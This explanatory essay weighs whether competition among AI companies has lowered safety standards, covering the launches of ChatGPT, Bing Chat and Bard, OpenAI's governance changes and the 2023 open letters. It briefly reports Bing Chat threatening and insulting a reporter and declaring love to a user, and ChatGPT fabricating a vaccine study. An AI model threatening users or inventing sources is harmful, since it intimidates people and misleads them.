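# The concern that AI companies race to release products and neglect safety

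## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text. Bass (2023) reported for Bloomberg that more than a million people used it within days. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic soon released rival chatbots. Since then, many researchers, members of the public and several governments have worried that AI companies compete to release products faster than they can make them safe.

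People have worried mostly about two harms, mass disinformation and loss of control. Disinformation is false or misleading content that people spread in order to deceive. (Misinformation is false content that people spread without meaning to deceive, as when a user repeats a chatbot's invented fact.) Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who cannot promptly stop or correct them. Most of the argument concerns deployment, when a company makes a model (the trained program behind a product like ChatGPT) available to users outside the company. Loss of control can begin earlier, while the company is still testing the model.

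### Three statements in one

The concern bundles together three statements, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others:

1. AI companies compete hard for users, money and staff.
2. This competition makes them do less for safety than they otherwise would.
3. The shortfall makes serious harm more likely.

Few people dispute that the companies compete. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted military use of its AI. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War the same month, and some users dropped ChatGPT for Anthropic's Claude in protest (Desmarais, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, 2026). By April Anthropic's valuation had reached $800 billion, level with OpenAI's. In a Financial Times commentary, *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) writes that the split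 between the two firms has produced a "race-like dynamic" towards ever more powerful models. But evidence that companies are moving fast does not by itself show that they neglect safety.

Suppose company A plans eight weeks of safety tests and a mid-June launch, and company B then announces a similar product for June 1. If A drops the last two weeks of tests to keep up, competition has reduced safety testing. But A could instead lower its price, hire away B's engineers, leave out an unfinished feature or launch second, and still test for the full eight weeks. Competition would then be just as intense without making the product less safe. It might even improve safety if customers prefer the company they trust more. The users who left ChatGPT over the military contract made a similar choice, though they objected to a customer rather than to the testing.

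The same is true across the drug industry, where companies gain a great deal from getting to market quickly but generally don't race each other to sell untested medicines. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, attributes this to regulation, liability law and market pressure, which together make drug companies pay for their safety failures.

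Whether a safety shortfall leads to harm is a separate question. A skipped test might have found nothing, and even a complete set of tests can miss an important fault. Tests before deployment do not always predict how a model behaves in real use, according to the CADE Project's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of an international expert review. Caution can also prove unnecessary. OpenAI was nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, but its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), later called that worry "misplaced" in *Our principles*.

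### How competition could lower safety

In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers its standards because the others might, and all end up worse off. Askell and colleagues drew on formal models of technological races to explain how AI companies could fall into one.

The argument starts from the premise that safety takes money and time that could have gone into building faster. A careful developer tests its system during development, assesses the likely effects before release, and is willing to delay or abandon a product that fails. If finishing first is more profitable than finishing second, a company can move up in the expected order by cutting back on this work. Its rivals move down, which gives each of them a reason to cut back too. Once everyone has done so, the order is roughly what it was at the start, but every company has a riskier product, and all of them would have preferred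 that nobody cut back. A price war has the same form, except that customers gain from it, while the public loses from a race to the bottom on safety.

The argument depends on conditions that may not hold. Companies have little reason to hurry if being first is worth little, and Askell and two colleagues conceded that late entrants often do better because they can copy the leader's research, learn what the market wants and wait for the rules to settle. They presented their analysis as a study of pessimistic scenarios and declined to make a forecast.

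They had a stronger case that the usual restraints might be weak in AI. Customers can punish an unsafe product only if they can tell it is unsafe, and few buyers can judge a neural network. Customers also have little reason to punish harm to other people, and both of the harms at issue here fall largely on people other than the customer. When AI-generated falsehoods erode trust in online sources, the damage is so diffuse that no court could easily attribute it to one company. A large enough accident could cost more than the developer or its insurer could pay.

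Companies could agree on a level of safety work and still compete on everything else. In September 2026 OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, 2026). Days earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down and asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had backed the call.

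Companies that wanted to be careful but could not do so alone would call for a joint slowdown. So would established firms that wanted less competition, and Yildirim found many people suspicious of the companies' motives. The call is therefore weak evidence that competition had been compromising safety.

### What would count as evidence

The claim is hard to test because nobody can observe how the same company would have developed the same model without rivals. The best available substitute is a change in safety work soon after a rival's move. The clearest case would be a company that schedules a test, learns of a competitor's launch date and cuts the test short to meet that date, particularly if messages from the time show that the competitor was the reason. It would also count if a company loosened a written safety standard soon after a rival loosened its own, or published a rule that lets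 it relax its safeguards if a competitor ships without them.

Other facts that often come up in the argument are much weaker evidence. Problems with a product after launch show that something went wrong, but not why. The same is true of a small safety budget, or of an employee who complains of neglect without connecting it to competition.

Evidence against the claim would include a company holding back a finished product while its rivals sell theirs, or standards rising across the industry after one company raises its own.

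In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the expert review mentioned above, states that "it has been argued" that developers' incentives fit badly with thorough risk assessment. This wording records an argument rather than a finding. According to the same passage, risk management varies highly between leading AI companies. Since these companies face much the same rivals at the same time, something other than competition must account for the differences between them.

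### Other explanations for the same facts

Inexperience is the simplest alternative explanation. Askell and colleagues pointed out that a company that is overconfident about its system may spend too little on safety even without competitors. Overconfidence comes easily when even the engineers cannot fully explain what a neural network does. If inexperience is the cause, a company's safety work should improve with practice, and its mistakes should be no worse in the weeks before a competitor's launch than at other times.

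Fast growth can produce the same neglect. OpenAI had about 100 employees in March 2019 and about 4,500 in 2026. Procedures that suit a small laboratory fail in a company forty times the size, whatever its competitors do. The effects of growth and competition are hard to separate here, since companies often grow fast because they have competitors to beat.

Another motive is the belief that cautious companies must stay in front. OpenAI's founding principles include the view that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AI affects society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI later added that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Altman also defends "iterative deployment", which means releasing successive models so that society can get used to each one. People who hold these views will release early and regard the release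 as part of their safety policy. They would not hurry without rivals, but their motive is not money, so limiting profits would do little to slow them down.

The last alternative is rivalry between states. In a January 2026 essay summarised by Semafor, Amodei argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. If this rivalry is what drives a company, an agreement among American developers to stop racing would leave most of the pressure in place.

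A decision can have several of these causes at once, and the people who made it may prefer to give the most flattering one. An executive would probably rather cite national security than a competitor's launch date. Records from the time of a decision are therefore better evidence than later explanations.

### OpenAI's structure, charter and conversion

OpenAI is an unusually good test case because its founders tried to protect it from commercial pressure. They set it up as a nonprofit in December 2015, with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

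In 2018, OpenAI published a Charter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The founders were already worried about a race in which nobody had time for safety precautions. They promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

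In principle, this promise directly counters a race to the bottom, since a leader whose nearest rival withdraws can slow down with less risk of being overtaken. But the promise is loose, because OpenAI decides which projects share its values and left the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

The nonprofit soon lacked the money for its plans. In March 2019, OpenAI said it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and it created a profit-making arm with capped returns (OpenAI 2019). The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the whole enterprise. Only a minority of directors could own stakes in the profit-making arm, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

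OpenAI later said that without the cap, it might have an incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something "potentially catastrophically dangerous". So OpenAI's leaders thought the pursuit of profit could push a developer into an unsafe release, and they designed the company with that risk in mind.

Microsoft supplied much of the money. It invested $1 billion in July 2019 and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019), then invested again in 2021. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI (2023) disclosed a further "multi-billion dollar investment", which Bass put at $10 billion. OpenAI's main backer was itself in a race, since Microsoft wanted an edge over Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Amazon.

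The board used its power over the company most visibly in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, who returned five days later. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated mission and consider people other than its shareholders. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, pointed out that the change would have left an entirely separate nonprofit doing charitable work with no explicit connection to AI safety. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and the restructuring it completed on October 28, 2025 kept the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in charge.

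The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares at closing, Microsoft roughly 27%, and staff and other investors 47%. All of them now own ordinary stock, which rises in value with the company. OpenAI has removed the cap on returns, which it once considered a necessary protection.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the legal conditions that the two states obtained instead. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt a model's release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board.

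On paper, these safeguards are stronger than those at most companies, but critics doubt that anyone will use them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman is an obvious counterexample, although it was soon reversed.

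The overlap between the two boards gives the critics a better argument. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page from autumn 2026. The second of the other two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline that OpenAI had agreed with California. The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company it supervises, with about $167 billion in shares and share rights at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

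OpenAI's public language has loosened over the same period. It dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured, as Gioino reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026). The principles Altman published in April 2026 omit the promise to stop competing and include a milder expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

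Desmarais went a little too far in taking the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer rival. In its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the new company would publish the 2018 Charter, and the Charter was still on its website in June 2026 with the promise intact. The timing also doesn't show that competition caused the omission. OpenAI left the promise out while Anthropic was drawing level with it in value, which fits the theory of a race to the bottom, but it would fit equally well if OpenAI had changed its mind about how to make AI safe.

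## How ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard were released

In autumn 2022 OpenAI was preparing to release a new model, GPT-4, early the next year, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. In mid-November its executives changed the plan and told staff to release a free public chatbot within two weeks, using GPT-3.5, an older model that software developers could already use. *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (Roose, 2023) reports that the plan changed because some executives feared rivals would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was ready, and expected public feedback on the old model to help them improve the new one.

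Roose's sources were anonymous, and employees who later spoke under their own names told the story differently. In The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), the researchers Liam Fedus and Christina Kim remembered a debate in which some colleagues wanted to wait for GPT-4, or at least for something more polished. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, decided to launch early with Altman's backing, because both thought it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, gave a more mundane reason on an OpenAI podcast (2025), saying that the approaching holidays gave the team a "natural forcing function".

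These reasons could all be true. Roose's version deserves some weight because he published it less than three months after the decision, and staff who speak publicly for their employer have little reason to volunteer that they feared competitors.

### What OpenAI tested, and how many people came

Team members told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that they applied the same safety standard to ChatGPT as to earlier models. GPT-3.5 had been available for months without disaster, so they asked whether the chatbot was any worse. OpenAI's staff and outside groups tried to break it, and trusted users got early access. The testers found unwanted answers, but GPT-3.5 already gave similar ones. Schulman worried most that the model made things up. Before the launch, the team checked that ChatGPT was somewhat more factual and safer than other models, "according to our limited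 evaluations", and went ahead.

The team did much of this work in a hurry. Kim told The Verge that the system was mostly complete when Schulman set the date, but that nobody had tested it for security weaknesses. The team cancelled Thanksgiving and spent much of the two weeks on red teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. A colleague recalled on the OpenAI podcast that the night before launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, asked the model ten hard questions and found about five of the answers acceptable.

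A two-week deadline limits how much a company can test. The clearest evidence of a race harming safety would be a planned test that a company cut because of a rival, but neither account describes a longer test schedule that OpenAI gave up to meet the deadline.

The comparison with GPT-3.5 had a weakness of its own. It covered what the model would do and left out how many people would use it, and a fault that matters little among software developers can matter a lot among the general public. OpenAI expected a small audience. It called ChatGPT a "research preview", and OpenAI warned in the announcement that the model "will sometimes respond to harmful instructions or exhibit biased behavior". In a poll of employees, most guesses ran from 10,000 to 50,000 users. The launch on November 30 was so quiet that many employees, some of them in safety roles, did not notice it, according to a passage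 from The Atlantic that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced. (OpenAI's board learned of it late as well.)

Within two months ChatGPT had more than 30 million users, a figure Roose got from two insiders. An estimate of 100 million also circulated at the time. It came from SimilarWeb, which estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions, and Willison thought Roose's figure was much more reliable.

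### Why Google and Meta had held back

Google already had comparable chatbots. It announced one called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to three people cited in *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times investigation from April 2023. In August 2022, Google began offering a later one, LaMDA, but only in a restricted version through a test app. After ChatGPT appeared, Google employees asked at a company meeting whether they had missed an opportunity. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the head of AI, Jeff Dean, replied that Google had similar technology but that a mistake would hurt Google more, because people have to be able to trust its answers (Newsio, 2022).

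Meta had been less cautious and had suffered for it. Its chatbot BlenderBot made racist comments in August 2022, though the company defended it and left it online. In November, shortly before ChatGPT's launch, Meta withdrew Galactica, a tool that summarised scientific research, after three days because critics found its summaries inaccurate and sometimes biased. ChatGPT also invented facts, but OpenAI kept it running. A Google employee quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) thought the public forgave OpenAI because it was newer and had "fewer sins to pay for". If so, concern for reputation restrains established AI companies more than newcomers, and a newcomer can influence how quickly the established ones release products.

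Google's earlier caution also had commercial reasons. A search engine that gives one answer has less room for advertisements than one that gives a page of links, and it may expose its owner to lawsuits when the answer is wrong. Google staff complained that fear of bad publicity was keeping good technology off the market. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's ethical AI team until the company forced her out in 2020, told the Inquirer that Google had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. Competition from ChatGPT provided that reason. On Gebru's account, competition changed Google's behaviour, but Google had never been especially devoted to safety.

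### Google's code red and Bard

Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022. According to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023), the company's whole agenda changed within nine days, as chief executive Sundar Pichai decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. Google also proposed a "green lane", a shorter process for assessing and reducing the harms its AI products might cause.

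Pichai's top lawyer, Kent Walker, took the message to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior executives who review the company's riskier technology. Jen Gennai, who led the team that checks products against Google's AI principles, attended the meeting. In a recording that The New York Times reviewed, she told her staff that Walker had said "This is the company priority" and then "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some of the executives answered that they would keep to their safety standards.

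Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in early February 2023. Neuron Makers recounts how Bard, in Google's promotional clip, wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. The mistake embarrassed Google because people go to it for facts, and anyone preparing the clip could have caught it with a web search. It is weak evidence about safety, because companies that aren't rushing also fail to check their advertisements.

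Google opened Bard to some users on March 21. By then its own reviewers had tried to stop it.

### Bing Chat's first two weeks

Microsoft had moved first, unveiling a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot on February 7. Semafor reported that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the audience that "the race starts today". Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying he hoped the move would make Google "come out and show that they can dance".

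Microsoft did test Bing Chat before releasing it. Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) dates the first tests of that model to late summer 2022. Microsoft and OpenAI staff deliberately tried to get harmful answers out of it with no safeguards in place. Other experts then ran several rounds of adversarial tests on Bing Chat itself. Microsoft also gave people access gradually through a waiting list, so that it could correct problems before most of the public could use Bing Chat.

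Within a week, users were posting strange conversations with Bing Chat. On February 14, Pringle (2023) collected some of the first in *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say*. In a long exchange with an Associated Press reporter, the chatbot complained about news coverage of its mistakes, denied making them and threatened to expose the reporter for spreading falsehoods. NBC DFW recounted that it then compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. GeekWire noted that the chatbot also declared its love for Roose, who could not sleep afterwards.

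Microsoft attributed the trouble to long conversations. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the chatbot's first week, it wrote that the model could lose track of what it was answering after 15 or more questions, and that it sometimes copied the user's tone. On February 17 Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day, saying this was meant to keep the model from getting confused. Users complained, and four days later the company raised the limits to six and 60 (Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*).

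Microsoft said that such long and intricate conversations were "not something we would typically find with internal testing", and that it had opened the preview to find them. This is only partly convincing, because a conversation of 15 questions takes less than an hour, and a tester could have held dozens of them in the months available. By April Microsoft was describing a system in which one program played the user in simulated conversations and GPT-4 checked them for harmful content, so by then it could study conversations in the laboratory. But testers who think of a product as a search engine are likely to test it with short queries. Microsoft had about five months with the model, so the company is at least as likely to have overlooked long conversations as to have rushed.

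Bing Chat behaved in ways its makers did not want, but this was not a loss of control, which also requires that the makers be unable to intervene. Microsoft could shorten the conversations whenever it chose to, and did so ten days after launch.

### Reviews overruled at Google

In April 2023, shortly after an open letter called for a pause in AI development, two press investigations described how Google had treated its safety reviewers. The New York Times spoke to 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) drew on accounts from 18 current and former Google employees. Both outlets also saw internal documents.

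The earliest episode was in December 2022, the month of the code red, when Gennai told her team that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Google scores a product in several categories before launch, and for child safety it must score 100 percent. For "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai suggested that a product might not need 99 percent and that "80, 85 percent, or something" could be enough.

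In February a Google employee posted an internal message that began "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people saw it, and many agreed. When Google asked staff to try Bard shortly before its release, one called it "a pathological liar". Another said it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its scuba-diving advice could be fatal.

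In March, two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation recommending that Google block the launch. People familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. She replied that the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment, and that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added risks they had missed. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates.

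The reviewers thought Bard was not ready and their recommendation was not followed, and Gennai's reply does not refute either fact. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive the faults of anything labeled an "experiment". By Gennai's own account, the label also meant that the people who had studied the risks did not decide whether to launch.

Her remarks in December come closer than anything else in this episode to showing that competition lowered a standard. She made them within weeks of a rival's launch and gave faster releases as the reason. They are limited evidence because she was talking about bias rather than disinformation or loss of control, and neither investigation reports the score Bard received. It is a fairly strong inference that Google would have kept Bard back without ChatGPT, since it had kept back Meena and most of LaMDA while no rival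 had a popular chatbot.

Some evidence suggests that the reviews had already been weak. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of most products were almost entirely voluntary. Gebru said that the people who warned of harm had never had much power: "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting." Some Google staff also believed that the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

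### Warnings and cuts at Microsoft

The warnings at Microsoft came much earlier, around May 2022, when ethicists and other employees wrote that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and erode the factual basis of modern society. Five current and former employees told The New York Times that the company did not consistently enforce its rules on responsible AI. Ethics specialists who asked what data OpenAI had used to build its models got no answer, according to three people involved. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that experts from across the company had worked on Bing and that key people had access to the data.

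In October 2022 Microsoft moved most members of its Ethics and Society team, which had advised product designers, into other groups. Axios' *Microsoft, Google race to bring generative AI to the office* (2023) quotes a recording of a meeting in which an executive, John Montgomery, told them that the pressure from Nadella and the chief technology officer to get OpenAI's models to customers "at a very high speed" was "very very high". Microsoft laid off the rest of the team in March 2023. Crampton said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics, and the company said that it was spending more on responsible AI than before.

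Montgomery made his remark a month before ChatGPT came out, which complicates the usual account that ChatGPT started the race and forced other companies to follow. Nadella had decided over the summer that the technology was ready and had pushed every product team to adopt it. Microsoft was still competing, but it was hurrying to use an advantage it already had, so an agreement to match a rival's pace would not have slowed it.

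The recording also does not link the speed to the reorganisation or to any particular test. Cost-cutting is a plausible cause of the later layoffs. Meta, Amazon and Google also reduced their responsible AI teams around this time, as technology companies dismissed more than 300,000 people (Fortune (2023)).

In March 2023, Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, wrote in an email that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about problems that the company could fix later. He argued that the first company with a new kind of product wins in the long run, and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks". This is the logic of a race to the bottom. But Schillace wrote the email after Bing Chat's launch, so it cannot explain the decision to launch it, and the published passages do not identify any safety check that anyone dropped because of the email.

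### The case for releasing early

The companies had a serious argument for releasing early. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models do what users want, told Heaven that it is very difficult to anticipate a system's real safety problems before people use it. Millions of users will try things that a laboratory's few hundred testers, who have similar ideas, did not think of. If the faults are going to appear anyway, it is better to find them while models are weak and few people depend on them. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy specialist at OpenAI, thought in early 2023 that the stakes were much higher than six months before but still lower than they might be a year later. A company can also undo a bad release. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on the OpenAI podcast that the idea is to let models "have contact with the world" and revert whatever goes wrong.

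Of the three launches, Bing Chat's supports this argument best, if one accepts that Microsoft's testers would not have found the hostile replies. Bard's supports it least, because Google's employees had described Bard's faults in writing before the public could use it, so the company did not need a launch to discover them.

OpenAI knew before it released ChatGPT that the chatbot invented facts, was biased and would break its rules for users who phrased a request cleverly. Agarwal said that the launch made known problems "bubble up and become critical", which suggests that publicity changed OpenAI's priorities more than what it knew. OpenAI did learn that people cared more about the chatbot's politics than Schulman had expected, and hardly anyone had foreseen the demand.

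That last surprise undermines the claim that the stakes were low. OpenAI's staff mostly expected 50,000 users at most, and two months later ChatGPT had 600 times as many. The company had gone almost directly from testing a prototype with about 50 friends and family members to opening it to anyone with an internet connection. Microsoft's waiting list worked better. A limited group of users brought out Bing Chat's hostile behaviour within a week, and the company changed the product before most people could use it. The events of these months therefore favour gradual release, in which the number of users grows as faults come to light, over opening a product to everybody at once.

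ChatGPT's launch probably also pushed other companies to release their own products, according to an article that the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, reproduced. In the same article the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, blamed the push to stay dominant for "toxic competition" and called it "a race to the bottom". Meta could withdraw Galactica and Microsoft could shorten Bing Chat's conversations, but OpenAI could not have ended Google's code red by taking ChatGPT offline. OpenAI's argument covers what its own product may do to users but leaves out what the launch may lead competitors to do. ChatGPT seemed harmless because it was a weak prototype, yet it led Google, a much larger company, to speed up its safety reviews.

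The argument also gets weaker as the products get more powerful, since it relies on the first failures being mild. Developers can learn from a chatbot that insults people without much harm, but a program that can spend money or send messages might do damage before anyone reverts it. OpenAI seems to have partly accepted this, since it tested GPT-4 for months before releasing it in March 2023. Turley told The Verge in 2024 that he wanted to introduce AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) as gradually as possible.

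## Public alarm and government responses since 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and for governments to impose one if the companies could not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would enforce. The pause would not have stopped other AI research or affected products already on sale, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023).

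The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" described "an out-of-control race" among the laboratories to build and release ever stronger AI. It raised both of the harms that people have feared most since, asking "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". The joint pause it proposed is a sensible remedy for a race, but the letter asserted that the companies were not taking enough care without giving an example of a test that anyone had skipped to keep up with a rival.

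### Who signed, and who gained

The letter had more than 1,100 signatures at its launch, according to Fortune (2023), and eventually 31,810. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks. Few people from the leading laboratories signed. Some of the early signatures were fake, including those of Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and the institute then began to verify each new one (PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*).

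Musk's signature caused more trouble than the fake ones. His foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor, and he was reportedly backing his own chatbot. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* described the suspicion that a ban on anything stronger than GPT-4, the most powerful model of the day, would hold OpenAI back while other companies, some of which employed signatories, improved their own models. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, called the idea "hilarious" and said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

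The suspicion is reasonable about Musk, who announced a rival company, xAI, that July, but it doesn't explain Bengio, who wasn't selling a chatbot. The threshold was also hard to apply. Margaret Mitchell, who once helped run Google's ethical AI team, told Reuters that nobody could say exactly what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". This hardly mattered, because no major developer announced a pause.

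### Hinton and the extinction statement

On May 1, 2023, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google. Hinton had done much of the research behind modern neural networks and shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun. He feared that fake images and text would leave people unable "to know what is true anymore", and he thought scientists should not expand AI further until they knew whether they could control it. He no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

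Hinton denied that he left Google to protest its conduct, though people sometimes cite his departure that way. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on his employer, and added that "Google has acted very responsibly" (DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023)).

Four weeks later, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat human extinction by AI as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

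The sentence is only 22 words long. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the reporter for Roose (2023), *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that listing 30 possible measures would have diluted the message. He also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had so far voiced their worries in private. The drawback of its brevity was that a chief executive could sign it without changing any launch dates. The laboratories' leaders had not signed the March letter, which asked them to stop some of their work, but the May statement made no specific request and did not mention a race.

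In a blog post the week before, however, Altman and two colleagues had suggested that the leading developers cooperate and that an international body be created, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also favoured government licences for makers of the most capable models. The signatures still matter to the question of neglect, because after May 2023 none of these three companies could claim that its leaders had never considered catastrophic risk.

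### Forecasts of cheap disinformation

The fear of disinformation predated the pause letter by several months. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described it soon after ChatGPT's launch, in Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*. His argument was mostly about cost. Russian troll farms (groups of people paid to post propaganda) had spent more than a million dollars a month during the 2016 US election campaign. By late 2022, Marcus wrote, anyone could own a custom-trained language model for less than $500,000 and then produce each new falsehood for almost nothing.

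He added that chatbots' tendency to invent facts, their best-known fault, would not hinder propagandists who want people to doubt everything, and might even help them. It is mainly a problem for companies that want to sell reliable answers. The researcher Shawn Oakley had asked ChatGPT to write about vaccines in the style of disinformation. It produced a claim that a Covid-19 vaccine worked in only about 2 of 100 people, and attributed this to a study in a real medical journal, which had published no such study.

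Marcus's other evidence was weaker for his purpose. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, had banned ChatGPT's answers because too many were wrong. Those users meant no harm, so this was misinformation, and it showed that a flood of bad text could swamp a useful site without showing that anyone would organise one. His calculation also covered only the cost of writing. A propagandist still has to get people to read a falsehood and believe it, and cheap text does little to lower either cost. (A later section compares the forecast with what happened.)

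Competition plays a small part in Marcus's argument. He thought the technology was already available to others because Meta had published its Galactica model, which it withdrew after three days, and a description of how it was built. On his view, even if a careful company prevented its own product from generating disinformation, other people's copies would still generate it.

### The dispute over present harms

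The sharpest early criticism of the pause letter came from researchers whose work it cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) accused the institute of "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds. The four researchers wrote that AI companies were already exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale, filling the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands, and that the letter addressed none of this. They called for rules requiring developers to disclose their training data and take responsibility for their products' outputs.

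The two camps agreed on more than their tone suggests. Gebru and her colleagues supported several of the letter's proposals, including watermarks to identify synthetic media. They also accepted that there was a race, which they called "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive" rather than a fixed path. The two camps disagreed about whose harms should come first, and about whether talk of superhuman systems flatters the firms that sell them. Bender called the letter a "hot mess" partly for that reason, according to Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*.

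Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another researcher the letter cited, told Reuters that AI does not need human-level intelligence to make nuclear war or climate change more dangerous. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*).

Hendrycks replied in the press release for the extinction statement that the world must deal with the harms people already feel and also look ahead, since few had thought about pandemics before Covid-19. This answers the charge of indifference to present harms, but it does not settle whether headlines about extinction displace headlines about bias because attention is limited.

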